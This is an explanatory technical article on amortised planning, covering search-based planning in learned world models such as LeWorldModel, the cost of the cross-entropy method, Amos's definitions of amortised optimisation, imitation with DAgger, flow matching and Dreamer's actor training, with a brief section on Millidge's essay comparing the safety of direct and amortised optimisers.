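# Amortised planning: training networks to replace search at test time

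## Planning by search in a learned model, and what it costs

Amortised planning means training a neural network to output the actions or plans that a search procedure would otherwise compute for each new situation. The idea comes up mainly in robot control and board games, where programs have long chosen their moves by search. They try out many courses of action in a model of the world and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. This search is flexible and often accurate, but it is slow, and the program has to repeat it each time it acts. An amortised planner does most of that computing in advance, during training.

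### States, actions, goals and models

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block across a table onto a marked target. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, here the position of the arm and the position and angle of the block. An *action* is one command to the motors. The system also needs a definition of success. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, this is a *reward*, a number that arrives after each action and whose total over time the system should maximise. Other systems use a *goal*, such as a photograph of the block on its target, and a *cost*, a number that grows with the distance from the goal.

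A *policy* is a function from the state, and the goal if there is one, to an action. For the block, it could be a network that takes a camera image and outputs a motor command. A policy can return either a single action or probabilities over actions (Boedecker and Diehl, 2021, lecture slides, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*). A *value function* estimates the future reward from a given state, or equivalently the remaining cost to the goal. This cost can differ a good deal from distance in space. A block five centimetres from the target with the arm on the wrong side may need more moves than a block ten centimetres away with the arm already behind it.

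A *world model* is a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Camera images are large, so many world models work on compressed versions of them. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a predictor takes that list and an action and predicts the next list. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor with a new action produces a *rollout*, a forecast of where a sequence of actions leads.

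Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) stress in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for such experiments, that a world model is not itself a policy and that some further procedure has to turn its predictions into behaviour. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search outside games, separates two ways of doing so. In background planning, a policy trains on imagined experience generated by the model. In decision-time planning, which includes search, the system consults the model when it must act.

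### Planning as optimisation

Search treats planning as a minimisation problem. Write $z_0$ for the encoding of the current image, $z_g$ for the encoding of the goal image and $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ for a plan of $H$ actions, where $H$ is the *horizon*. The predictor rolls the plan forward, starting from $\hat z_0 = z_0$:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad t = 0, \dots, H-1,$$

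and the planner looks for the actions that bring the last predicted state closest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}} \; \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

This version of the cost depends only on the end of the rollout, so a plan that pushes the block away and then brings it back scores as well as a direct push if both end in the same place.

If the planning horizon is too short, the planner misses any solution that begins with a detour, such as moving the arm round to the far side of the block. But *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a world model trained on video and tested on real robot arms, explains that long horizons are hard because prediction errors accumulate along the rollout and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with its length. With ten options per action, there are 100,000 possible plans of five actions and ten billion of ten actions.

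The usual compromise is *model predictive control* (MPC). The planner optimises a plan over the full horizon, the robot executes only the first few actions, and the planner then plans again from a new camera image. The number of actions between one plan and the next is the replanning interval. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) points out that replanning corrects for model errors and outside disturbances. If the block slips, for example, the next plan starts from its actual position. The robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* execute a single action before replanning. With a shorter interval, the robot corrects mistakes sooner, but the planner has to run more searches.

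### LeWorldModel and its four tasks

Several 2026 papers on planning test their methods on the same small world model, introduced in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). It has about 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), roughly 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor. The encoder turns each image into a list of 192 numbers. The model trains on recorded images and actions, without rewards, in a few hours on one graphics processor. Training mainly reduces the error in predicting the next encoding. An encoder that mapped every image to the same list would make prediction perfect but useless, so a second term in the training objective pushes the encodings to spread out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud.

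The model comes with four simulated tasks, each specified by a goal image:

- Two-Room: a dot must travel from one room to a target in the other through the only door.
- Push-T: a dot pushes a T-shaped block until it matches a target position and angle, a flat version of the robot and its block.
- Reacher: an arm with two joints, moving in a plane, must bring both joints into a target configuration.
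- OGBench-Cube: a robot arm in three dimensions picks up a cube and places it at a target location.

In the standard test, the start is a frame from a recorded episode, the goal is the frame 25 steps later, and the planner has 50 actions to get there. This guarantees that every goal is reachable, and it also makes the test problems closely resemble the training data.

### The cross-entropy method

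Maes and colleagues plan with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which searches by repeated sampling. LeWorldModel's predictor advances five motor commands at a time, and the planning horizon is five of these blocks, so a plan covers 25 commands. Each command in Push-T has two components, so CEM has to find good values for 50 numbers.

1. Give each of the 50 numbers a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
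2. Draw 300 complete plans from these curves.
3. Roll each plan out in the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest cost, the *elites*.
5. Move each bell curve to the mean and variance of the elites.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 30 rounds in all, and return the final means as the plan.

In the first round, nearly all the candidates are aimless movements. A few happen to nudge the block the right way, and the second round draws its candidates from around those. The bell curve for each command narrows quickly if the elites have similar values for it, and otherwise stays wide so that the search keeps exploring. The method needs only costs from the world model, so it works with any model that can produce a rollout.

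Maes and colleagues note that CEM may settle on a plan that is not the best one, and that it struggles as the number of action components grows. Averaging the elite plans can also fail, because if half of them move the arm round the left of the block and half round the right, their mean goes straight into the block.

A search is also limited by the cost function it minimises. In Two-Room, two points on either side of the wall can look close even when the route between them is long. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) kept LeWorldModel and CEM but replaced the distance between encodings with a trained value function. Success in Two-Room rose from 84% to 100% for goals 25 steps away and from 13% to 73% for goals 100 steps away. Much of the failure therefore came from the cost function, and a more thorough search for the smallest distance would not have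 fixed it.

### Other ways to search

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples plans in rounds, but it averages candidates with weights that fall exponentially with cost, whereas CEM weights all elites equally. Gradient-based planning differentiates the predicted cost with respect to the actions and repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction that lowers the cost.

Gradients indicate which way to change each command, which could make planning more efficient, but their success on Push-T depends heavily on the optimiser and the world model. Maes and colleagues measured 96% success for CEM in LeWorldModel, 84% for gradient planning with Adam (a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes) and 26% for plain gradient descent. With PLDM, an earlier world model, Adam and CEM performed about equally, at 80% and 78%.

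Board games need a different procedure because a player chooses from a list of legal moves instead of setting continuous motor commands. *Monte Carlo tree search* starts from the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, the program follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have scored well or been tried rarely. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, estimates its value by playing on at random or applying a value function, and updates the average scores of all the moves on the path. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this growth as incremental and asymmetric, with promising lines searched more deeply than poor ones. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, waits for the reply and searches again, just as MPC replans after each action.

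### The price of one plan

The cost of a CEM plan follows directly from its settings. In LeWorldModel, 300 candidates over 30 rounds make 9,000 rollouts, and each rollout takes five steps of the predictor:

$$300 \times 30 \times 5 = 45{,}000 \text{ predictor calls.}$$

*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) reports this figure and uses the term "planning tax" for the mismatch between how little compute a prediction takes and how much a decision takes. The encoder, by comparison, processes only the current image and the goal image. The figure of 45,000 calls assumes 30 rounds, which Nguyen and colleagues ran on all four tasks. Maes and colleagues ran 30 rounds only on Push-T and 10 rounds, or 15,000 calls, on the other three.

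LeWorldModel's planner executes all 25 commands in a plan before it replans, so a 50-command episode takes two plans and 90,000 calls, or 1,800 per command. Replanning after every command would take 50 plans and 2.25 million calls. The longer interval reduces the number of calls, but the planner executes 24 of every 25 commands without using a new observation of the scene.

Parallel hardware shortens planning somewhat, because the 300 rollouts in a round are independent and a graphics processor can run them side by side. But the rounds must run in order, since each draws its samples from the results of the one before. The steps within a rollout must also run in order, since each needs the previous prediction. That leaves 30 × 5 = 150 passes through the predictor that must run one after another, however many processors are available. The model is small enough that the wait is tolerable, and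 Maes and colleagues report a full plan in under a second.

Planning is much slower with larger models. The predictor in *V-JEPA 2* has about 300 million parameters, and choosing each action took 16 seconds, even though the planner searched only one action ahead, with 800 samples and 10 rounds. In the same experiment, Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action with a tenth of the samples. Picking up an object and putting it down took up to 18 actions, so planning alone could take nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour with Cosmos.

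One response is to search less, but this can reduce performance. *RT-HCP* (2025), which deals with learning directly on physical robots, notes that larger CEM settings improve performance but lengthen the delay before the robot can act. Another response is to use a more efficient search method. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) compared CEM and MPPI with planners from classical robotics that grow a tree of reachable states and then refine the resulting path. On Push-T, the tree planners completed more tasks in about a sixth of the time, with roughly a tenth of the predictor calls. The figure of 45,000 calls therefore applies to CEM at its usual settings, not to all planning in a learned model. Other planners can need much less computation, so comparing a replacement for search only with default CEM exaggerates its advantage.

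CEM as described above also reuses nothing from earlier searches. Every search begins from the same bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, even if the robot solved an almost identical problem a minute earlier. The whole procedure is a function that takes a state and a goal and returns an action. In the words of Stanford's course notes, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, "the planner is the policy." A network can learn to approximate such a function from many solved or simulated problems, and then answer each new one in a pass or two. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes this as spreading the computation needed for optimisation over many similar problems, with robot control among the main examples.

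Moving the computation into training raises the questions of how much worse the network's actions are than those a search would have found for the same problem, and how well the network handles changed conditions. Given an unfamiliar goal, a search can still roll out candidates and compare them, as far as the world model remains reliable. A network that no longer uses the model has only what it learned in training, which may not cover a new goal, block or room.

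## What it means to amortise a planner

On Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner receives 384 numbers, 192 for the current image and 192 for the goal image. After 45,000 predictor calls, CEM returns a plan of 50 numbers. An amortised planner has to do roughly the same job in one or a few passes of a network. Amos defines this precisely, in general terms that cover planning and many other uses of optimisation.

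### Amos's definition

The definition starts from a family of optimisation problems that share an objective $f$ and differ in a *context* $x$:

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x).$$

Here $y$ is a candidate solution, $f(y; x)$ is its cost in context $x$, and $y^\star(x)$ is a solution with the lowest cost. An amortised optimisation method adds a distribution over contexts, a model that outputs a solution for any context, and a loss for training it. For a planner in LeWorldModel, the parts are as follows.

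| Part | Meaning | In planning |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | what differs from one problem to the next | the encodings of the current image and the goal image |
| $y$ | a candidate solution | a plan $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ |
| $f(y; x)$ | the cost of that solution | the distance from the goal after a rollout of the plan |
| $p(x)$ | how often each context occurs | the mix of starts and goals in training |
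| $\hat y_\theta(x)$ | a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ | a network that outputs a plan, or only its first action |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | the training loss | the difference from CEM's plan, or the predicted cost of the network's own plan |

Training minimises the average loss over $p(x)$, so the network becomes accurate mainly on problems that are common under that distribution. Amos notes that a reinforcement learning policy covers only the states in one system's stored experience, not every possible control problem. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) propose that human reasoning depends in the same way on which problems are common. In their experiment, the mix of questions determined whether people gave too little weight to new evidence or to their prior beliefs.

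The choice of $x$ also affects which goals the network can handle. If $x$ is only the current image, the network has one goal built into its parameters, and the input can't specify another. If $x$ also includes a goal image, the network can handle many goals, provided training covered enough of them.

Amortisation requires a family of problems. Amos gives the Wasserstein GAN as an example of a method that doesn't amortise. It trains an image generator alongside a second network that estimates how far the generated images are from real ones. That estimate is the solution to an optimisation problem, which changes as the generator improves. Solutions to earlier versions of the problem are not needed again, and the second network only uses its latest solution as the starting point for the next. By the same reasoning, a robot that starts each search from its previous plan saves computation but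 does not amortise planning.

### Full and partial amortisation

Amos calls a model *fully amortised* if it outputs a solution at test time without accessing $f$, and *semi-amortised*, or partly amortised, if it does access $f$ at test time, typically over several rounds of improvement. Both kinds may use $f$ in training.

In planning, computing $f$ means rolling a plan out in the world model and measuring the distance to the goal. A fully amortised planner therefore uses neither the predictor nor the cost function when it acts, though it may still use the encoder to prepare its inputs. A partly amortised planner could output a first guess and then adjust it with a few rollouts. For example, Sommer and Schilling trained a network that revises a plan using the plan's predicted value and gradient. It uses nine rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM.

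A partly amortised planner can reject a plan that scores badly in the model, but a fully amortised one outputs its plan regardless, unless the designer adds a check. Amos suggests adding one when the quality of a solution is quick to measure, and using a standard solver for the cases that the network handles poorly. But a planner with this check uses $f$ at test time, so it is only partly amortised.

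Usage of the word "planner" varies. Sommer and Schilling reserve it for systems that check each decision against the world model, and call a network that acts without this check an amortised policy.

### Where the term comes from

Amos traces the use of "amortised" in optimisation to statistics, where *inference* means working back from observations to their likely causes. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) argued that humans and robots face many similar inference problems and can therefore do part of the work in advance. Their method would now be called partly amortised, because it learned to guess causes directly from observations but then used the guesses as proposals in a sampling procedure that could accept or reject them.

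Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for this kind of reuse in people. Most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Participants saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and judged whether particular officers would defect. One of the harder questions contained a simpler one. When the simpler question came first, people's answers to it correlated weakly (0.28) with their answers to the harder one. When the order was reversed, the correlation was not significant. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the simpler one had come first.

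In machine learning, the standard example is the variational autoencoder, a model from 2014 that describes each image by a small set of hidden variables. For an image $x$, it needs a probability distribution over those variables, with parameters $\lambda$ such as a mean and a variance. The best parameters solve

$$\lambda^\star(x) \in \arg\max_{\lambda} \; \mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda; x),$$

where the ELBO (evidence lower bound) is high if the distribution explains the image well and stays close to a fixed starting distribution. A separate optimisation for every image would be slow, so the variational autoencoder trains an encoder network to output $\lambda$ directly. On handwritten digits, Amos measured 0.4 milliseconds for the encoder on a batch of 1,024 images. The optimiser Adam took about 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality.

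The encoder uses the same parameters for every image, so what it learned from some images affects how it handles others. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2022), which combines both kinds of inference in a model of the brain, points out that this can be a disadvantage, because memoryless inference is unaffected by bias from earlier data. CEM has the same advantage over an amortised planner, since an unusual batch of training problems can distort the world model but not the way CEM searches.

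Some authors now use the term more loosely. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, describes a short correct answer as amortised inference and computation at test time as "un-amortized inference". It says in a footnote that this is an analogy to the technical meaning.

### Imitation, compression, caching and model-free learning

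*Behavioural cloning* trains a network to reproduce an expert's actions. If the expert is CEM, cloning it amortises CEM. If the expert is a person steering the robot arm, the training procedure can be identical, but nobody has written down the person's objective. Amos calls this a crucial difference from the other applications in the tutorial. Cloning a person counts as amortised optimisation only if we assume the person's actions are optimal for some objective. Without knowing that objective, we cannot measure how far the network's actions fall short of the best ones.

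Engineers also compress a large network by training a smaller one to reproduce its outputs. The large network already answers in a fixed number of passes and may not solve an optimisation problem for each input. A search, by contrast, can run longer on a hard case, using more samples or rounds. A network trained to copy the search cannot do this unless the designer adds some search back.

Storing solved cases is closer to amortisation. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortised inference as using earlier solutions or other precomputation to solve later problems faster, which includes storing solved cases. Gershman and Goodman treat caching as one simple form, but add that exact repeats are rare, since every small movement of the head gives the eyes a slightly different image. A plain lookup table would therefore be nearly useless to a robot with a camera.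 One version of the program by Stuhlmüller and colleagues instead retrieves the most similar stored cases and samples an answer from a distribution fitted to those cases' solutions. This fits Amos's definition reasonably well, with the stored cases as the parameters $\theta$, because the method produces answers for problems it has not met before.

*Model-free* reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without a world model, partly overlaps with amortisation. Many of its methods train a critic $Q(x, u)$, which estimates the future reward after action $u$ in state $x$, and an actor, which outputs an action. Amos treats the actor as a fully amortised solver of $\max_u Q(x, u)$, the problem of finding the action with the highest estimated reward. For a simulated humanoid with 17 joint torques to set, the actor maximised the same critic about 1,000 times faster than the Adam optimiser.

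Such an actor amortises an optimisation problem, but not one that involves planning in a world model. Having a world model and optimising at test time are separate properties. A system can search over actions using a critic and no world model, or rely heavily on a world model in training and never use it afterwards.

### Four hard cases

Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning systems, trains an actor inside its world model. The model rolls out imagined futures in which the actor chooses the actions, and training adjusts the actor to raise their predicted value. Dreamer does not search even in training, so the actor has no planner to copy, but the definition of amortisation does not require anyone to solve the problems by search first. The context is the current state, the objective is the predicted value of a rollout, and the actor outputs an action without computing that value. Dreamer's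 actor is therefore fully amortised, and Sommer and Schilling classify it the same way. The objective keeps changing during training as the model and the value estimates improve, so the actor always lags behind the latest version.

**AlphaZero's policy network alone.** AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search with a network that outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the result. In training, the program plays against itself and adjusts the move probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. With the search switched on, AlphaZero is partly amortised. With the search off, and the program playing the most probable move, it is fully amortised, because the network learned to output what the search would have returned. Amos's definitions cover only continuous solutions, so they fit a list of move probabilities but not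 a choice among legal moves. Even a network that copied the search perfectly would repeat the search's errors, since the search ran for a limited time.

A chess program with a learned value function but no policy network can play greedily by estimating the value of the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best result. The value function estimates how well good play will turn out, which corresponds to the minimum cost $\min_y f(y; x)$. Amos's model must output the solution $y$ itself, so a value function alone is not an amortised planner. The whole program does output a move, but it finds that move by searching one move deep using the rules of the game. It is partly amortised because the network replaces the search beyond that move.

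The answer is less clear if the program has a critic $Q(x, u)$ and needs no rules to predict the next position, because it then depends on how we specify $f$. If the problem is $\max_u Q(x, u)$, comparing all the legal moves solves it exactly, and nothing is amortised. If the problem is the original one of winning the game, nearly all the computation was done during training.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced CEM in LeWorldModel with an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes the current encoding, the goal encoding and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. They describe this as amortising planning, although they trained the network without CEM or the predictor. Each training example comes from a recorded episode, with a frame up to 50 steps ahead as the goal and the demonstrator's action at the current frame as the correct output.

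The recorded actions led to the goal frame, so the recorded plan ends at zero distance from the goal. If the cost depends only on where the plan ends, no plan can do better, and the demonstrations are exact solutions to the goal-reaching problem. But Nguyen and colleagues also state the problem with a cost that sums the distance to the goal over all remaining steps. Under that cost, an episode that wanders before reaching the goal is a poor solution, yet the network still learns from it.

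At test time, the network replaces CEM and needs neither the predictor nor the cost function, so it counts as a fully amortised planner. It fits the rest of the definition less closely, because its training solutions come from demonstrators who may have had a different objective. Learning from demonstrations also complicates comparisons with CEM, because the demonstrations took place in the actual environment, whereas CEM optimises inside a world model that contains errors. The network could therefore do better than the search it replaces, and a difference in success between the two does not isolate the amortisation gap, which is the extra cost of the network's solution under the same model and objective.

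### Direct and amortised optimisers

In *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, AI researcher Beren Millidge applies these terms to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and concludes that amortised systems are probably safer.

The essay begins by dividing optimisers into two kinds. A *direct* optimiser works out its answer when a new situation arises, as tree search does. An *amortised* optimiser learns a mapping from situations to solutions, then generalises to new cases. One reader of the essay gives an example from language models. A developer with a reward model, a network that scores answers, can generate many answers to each question and keep the best one, or can train the language model on those scores until its first answer is usually good.

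Millidge links amortised optimisation closely to model-free reinforcement learning and direct optimisation to model-based methods. Dreamer does not fit this pairing because it uses a world model to learn but not to act.

The next premise is that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would make the best possible prediction of what solutions look like, given its training data. If a fixed dataset contains no solutions of a certain quality, more computation will not add them. Another reader objects that in reinforcement learning, extra computation mostly goes into gathering more experience, so the data improve too. AlphaZero supports the objection, because its search produces better moves than its network would alone, and the network then learns from those moves.

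Millidge also argues that direct optimisers need far less data. A chess program with tree search needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games. *Search for Concepts* (Reddy, Guerrero and Mitra, 2022) provides some support from computer vision. In breaking images down into visual concepts, direct optimisation generalised better, missed fewer correct answers and typically needed less data than methods based on amortised inference. But this result covers only one kind of problem, and planning in a learned world model loses much of the data advantage because the model itself needs training data.

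The safety argument depends most on how the two kinds of optimiser behave in unfamiliar situations. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways it never has before. An amortised optimiser is limited by how well its network generalises, so Millidge expects it to stay close to its earlier behaviour and to improve predictably with scale. On this view, the safety of a direct optimiser depends entirely on its reward function, whereas designers can also shape an amortised optimiser through its training data.

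Readers of the essay challenge the predictability claim. Regular improvement on familiar data does not show how a network will behave on unfamiliar data, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar cases in advance. Behaviour can also be predictable and still unsafe. For example, a robot that repeats a familiar movement after someone has moved the table may break something. Millidge also concedes that a network might learn to run a search internally and only look amortised from the outside.

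Another objection is that most strong systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. Millidge agrees, and cites the game-playing programs AlphaGo and EfficientZero, which use learned policies to start the search from good candidates and learned value functions to cut it short. People also switch between habit and deliberate planning, and Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mainly amortised hybrid. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary by another author, treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum.

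This weakens the safety conclusion more than the distinction itself. A hybrid that does 95% of its computing in training could still find an unprecedented plan if its remaining search covers a wide range of plans. If the search can only choose among a few plans proposed by the network, the hybrid may behave much as the network would alone. The share of computation done in training is therefore a poor guide to a hybrid's behaviour. How far the search can depart from the network's proposals matters more, as does how reliable the model and the objective are for the plans it finds when it departs from them.

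## How an amortised planner is trained

A network can learn to plan by copying plans that a search has found. It can also learn without solved examples, by adjusting its parameters to improve the predicted outcomes of its own plans. A third option is to train the network alongside a search that uses it, so that each improves the other. These methods differ in how much computation training takes and in the weaknesses of the finished planner.

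### Copying a search

Suppose CEM has solved a large set of Push-T problems. For each context $x$ (a start and a goal), the training set then contains CEM's plan $y^\star(x)$. Regression adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring its own plan $\hat y_\theta(x)$ close to that one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, \lVert y^\star(x) - \hat y_\theta(x) \rVert^2 .$$

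This is behavioural cloning with CEM as the expert. Once the solutions exist, training needs neither the cost $f$ nor its gradient, which Amos counts as an advantage when the cost is slow to compute. But finding the solutions can take a lot of computation. At 45,000 predictor calls per plan, CEM needs 450 million calls to solve 10,000 training problems.

Squared error is also a crude measure of how good a plan is. Amos shows that two outputs equally far from the correct solution can have very different objective values. A one-centimetre error hardly matters while the arm crosses an empty part of the table, but near the block it can make the arm miss.

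Regression can fail badly when a situation has several good plans. Suppose a robot has to steer round an obstacle straight ahead, where −1 means hard left, +1 means hard right, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 ends in a collision. CEM draws its candidates at random, so it may go left in one search and right in the next, even from the same position. If half the training plans are −1 and half are +1, a network that outputs $c$ has an expected squared error of

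$$\tfrac12 (c+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (c-1)^2 = c^2 + 1 .$$

The loss is smallest at $c = 0$, which steers straight into the obstacle. It is 1 there, compared with 2 for either of the two safe plans. More data would not help, because the formula already gives the loss for an unlimited supply. An uneven split may not help either. If 70% of the plans go right, the best output is 0.4, which still hits the obstacle.

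Training the network to output a bell curve instead of a single number changes little. The curve that fits these plans best has mean 0 and variance 1, and about 38% of draws from it end in a collision. A better solution is to divide the range of actions into options and output a probability for each, so that left and right can each receive half. But this is impractical for whole plans, because with ten options for each of the 50 numbers in a Push-T plan, the network would have to output $10^{50}$ probabilities.

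Generative planners learn to draw samples from the distribution of good plans. One way to train them is *flow matching*, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, use to generate video frames. Applied to planning, it takes a good plan $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$, mixes them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict the direction from the noise to the plan:

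$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau x_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert f_\theta(x_\tau, \tau) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2 .$$

To produce a plan, the system starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction until $\tau$ reaches 1.

The loss is again a squared error, but now the network receives the half-finished plan as an input. In the steering example, the input at $\tau = 0$ is pure noise, and the best guess at the finished plan is the average, 0. At $\tau = 0.5$, an input of 0.3 means the plan has a 77% chance of going right, and the best guess rises to 0.54. At $\tau = 0.8$, the same input gives a best guess of almost exactly 1. Noise therefore ends at +1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below.

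A single full step from noise would produce the average again, so the planner needs several passes through the network. According to Hafner and colleagues, diffusion models, the family of generators that includes flow matching, usually need 64 or more. Hafner and colleagues use a variant called a shortcut model, which also learns to predict in one step where two smaller steps would lead. It produces good samples in two or four steps.

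### Compounding errors

A network can copy its teacher closely on the training data and still fail over a long run of actions, because each action affects which state comes next. If CEM always brings the arm cleanly up to the block, the training data contain no examples of an arm stuck on the wrong side. A small error by the network can leave the arm there, and because the network was never trained on the right action for that state, it may then make a larger error.

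Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ actions, with a cost between 0 and 1 for each action, and let $\pi^\star$ be the teacher. If the network disagrees with the teacher at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the teacher visits, then

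$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2 \epsilon .$$

The network has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ actions, so the bound grows with $T^2$. With an error rate of 1% over 50 actions, the bound allows an extra cost of 25 out of a possible 50. Over 100 actions, it allows the maximum of 100. This is a worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with $T^2$.

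Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which collects training examples from the states that the network itself reaches:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first network on them.
2. Run the network and record the states it visits.
3. Obtain the teacher's action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new network.
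5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the network that does best on separate test runs.

The early networks may wander into irrelevant states, so the teacher can take some of the actions in the first few rounds.

DAgger needs a teacher that can choose an action in any state, which a search can do given enough computing time. Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner as the teacher for the video game Super Mario Bros. *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) extends DAgger to teachers that use model predictive control.

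The guarantee for DAgger is linear in $T$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the single policy that best fits the states from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. If $u$ is 2, an error rate of 1% over 50 actions adds at most 1 plus that amount to the total cost.

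The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It also assumes that the training loss is bounded and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which is generally false for deep networks. The advantage depends on whether the teacher can recover. If one bad push knocks the block off the table, no later action can undo it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. $\epsilon_N$ may also be larger than $\epsilon$, because the network has to fit a wider range of states.

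More recent theory is more favourable to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, $-\log \pi(a^\star \mid s)$, which is large when the network gives the teacher's action $a^\star$ a low probability. They proved that with this loss, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with the horizon. The proof requires a teacher that always acts the same way in the same state, and a network that shares its parameters across time steps and can represent the teacher exactly. Under those conditions, methods such as DAgger cannot do better without further assumptions about the set of possible policies. In tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not widen the gap between network and teacher when rewards were scaled to the episode length.

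CEM does not fit these conditions well. Its plans depend on random samples, and Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can return when the teacher acts randomly, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A small network may also be unable to reproduce exactly what CEM computes with 45,000 predictor calls. Foster and colleagues expect that, in practice, cloning is often unstable and querying the teacher often helps. A designer who has enough compute for the extra searches therefore still has good reason to use DAgger.

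### Training on the predicted cost

A network can do without a teacher if training minimises the cost of the network's own plans:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f(\hat y_\theta(x); x).$$

In LeWorldModel, the cost comes from a rollout of the predictor, which is itself a network, so the chain rule gives the effect of each parameter on the cost:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \hat y_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta} \right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y f(\hat y_\theta(x); x) \right].$$

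The second factor, $\nabla_y f$, is the gradient that gradient-based planning uses at test time to correct a single plan, which the planner then discards. Training instead uses this gradient to correct parameters that the network uses for every problem.

This loss avoids the averaging problem. In the steering example, −1 and +1 both have the lowest cost, so the network can settle on either. But training can get stuck if every collision has the same cost, because the gradient is then zero throughout the obstacle, and a network that starts by steering straight ahead gets no signal about which way to turn.

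Amos conjectures that the method works best on problems that a gradient-based optimiser could solve from scratch. By that standard, Push-T in LeWorldModel is promising but not ideal, since gradient planning with Adam usually succeeded there but did worse than CEM. Amos also thinks a network might solve a problem that a gradient-based optimiser can't solve alone, because the network learns from other problems too. When only a few problems have known solutions, Amos suggests combining this loss with regression.

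The Dreamer systems train their actors on the predicted value of imagined rollouts. In the original version, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced, each rollout starts from a state in recorded experience and runs for 15 steps, and a critic estimates the reward after the last one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the target that combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

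$$V_t^\lambda = \hat r_t + \gamma \left( (1-\lambda)\, v(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^\lambda \right),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v$ is the critic and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later rewards slightly less weight. With $\lambda = 0$, the target uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, it adds up all the rewards in the rollout and consults the critic only at the end. Dreamer used 0.95.

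Dreamer trains the actor to raise $V^\lambda$, using gradients that pass back through the imagined states and actions, and trains the critic to predict $V^\lambda$. Randomly sampling actions would normally block the gradient, so Dreamer computes each action as $\tanh(\mu + \sigma \varepsilon)$, where the network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is sampled separately. This lets the gradient pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The actor then collects new experience in the real environment to train the world model.

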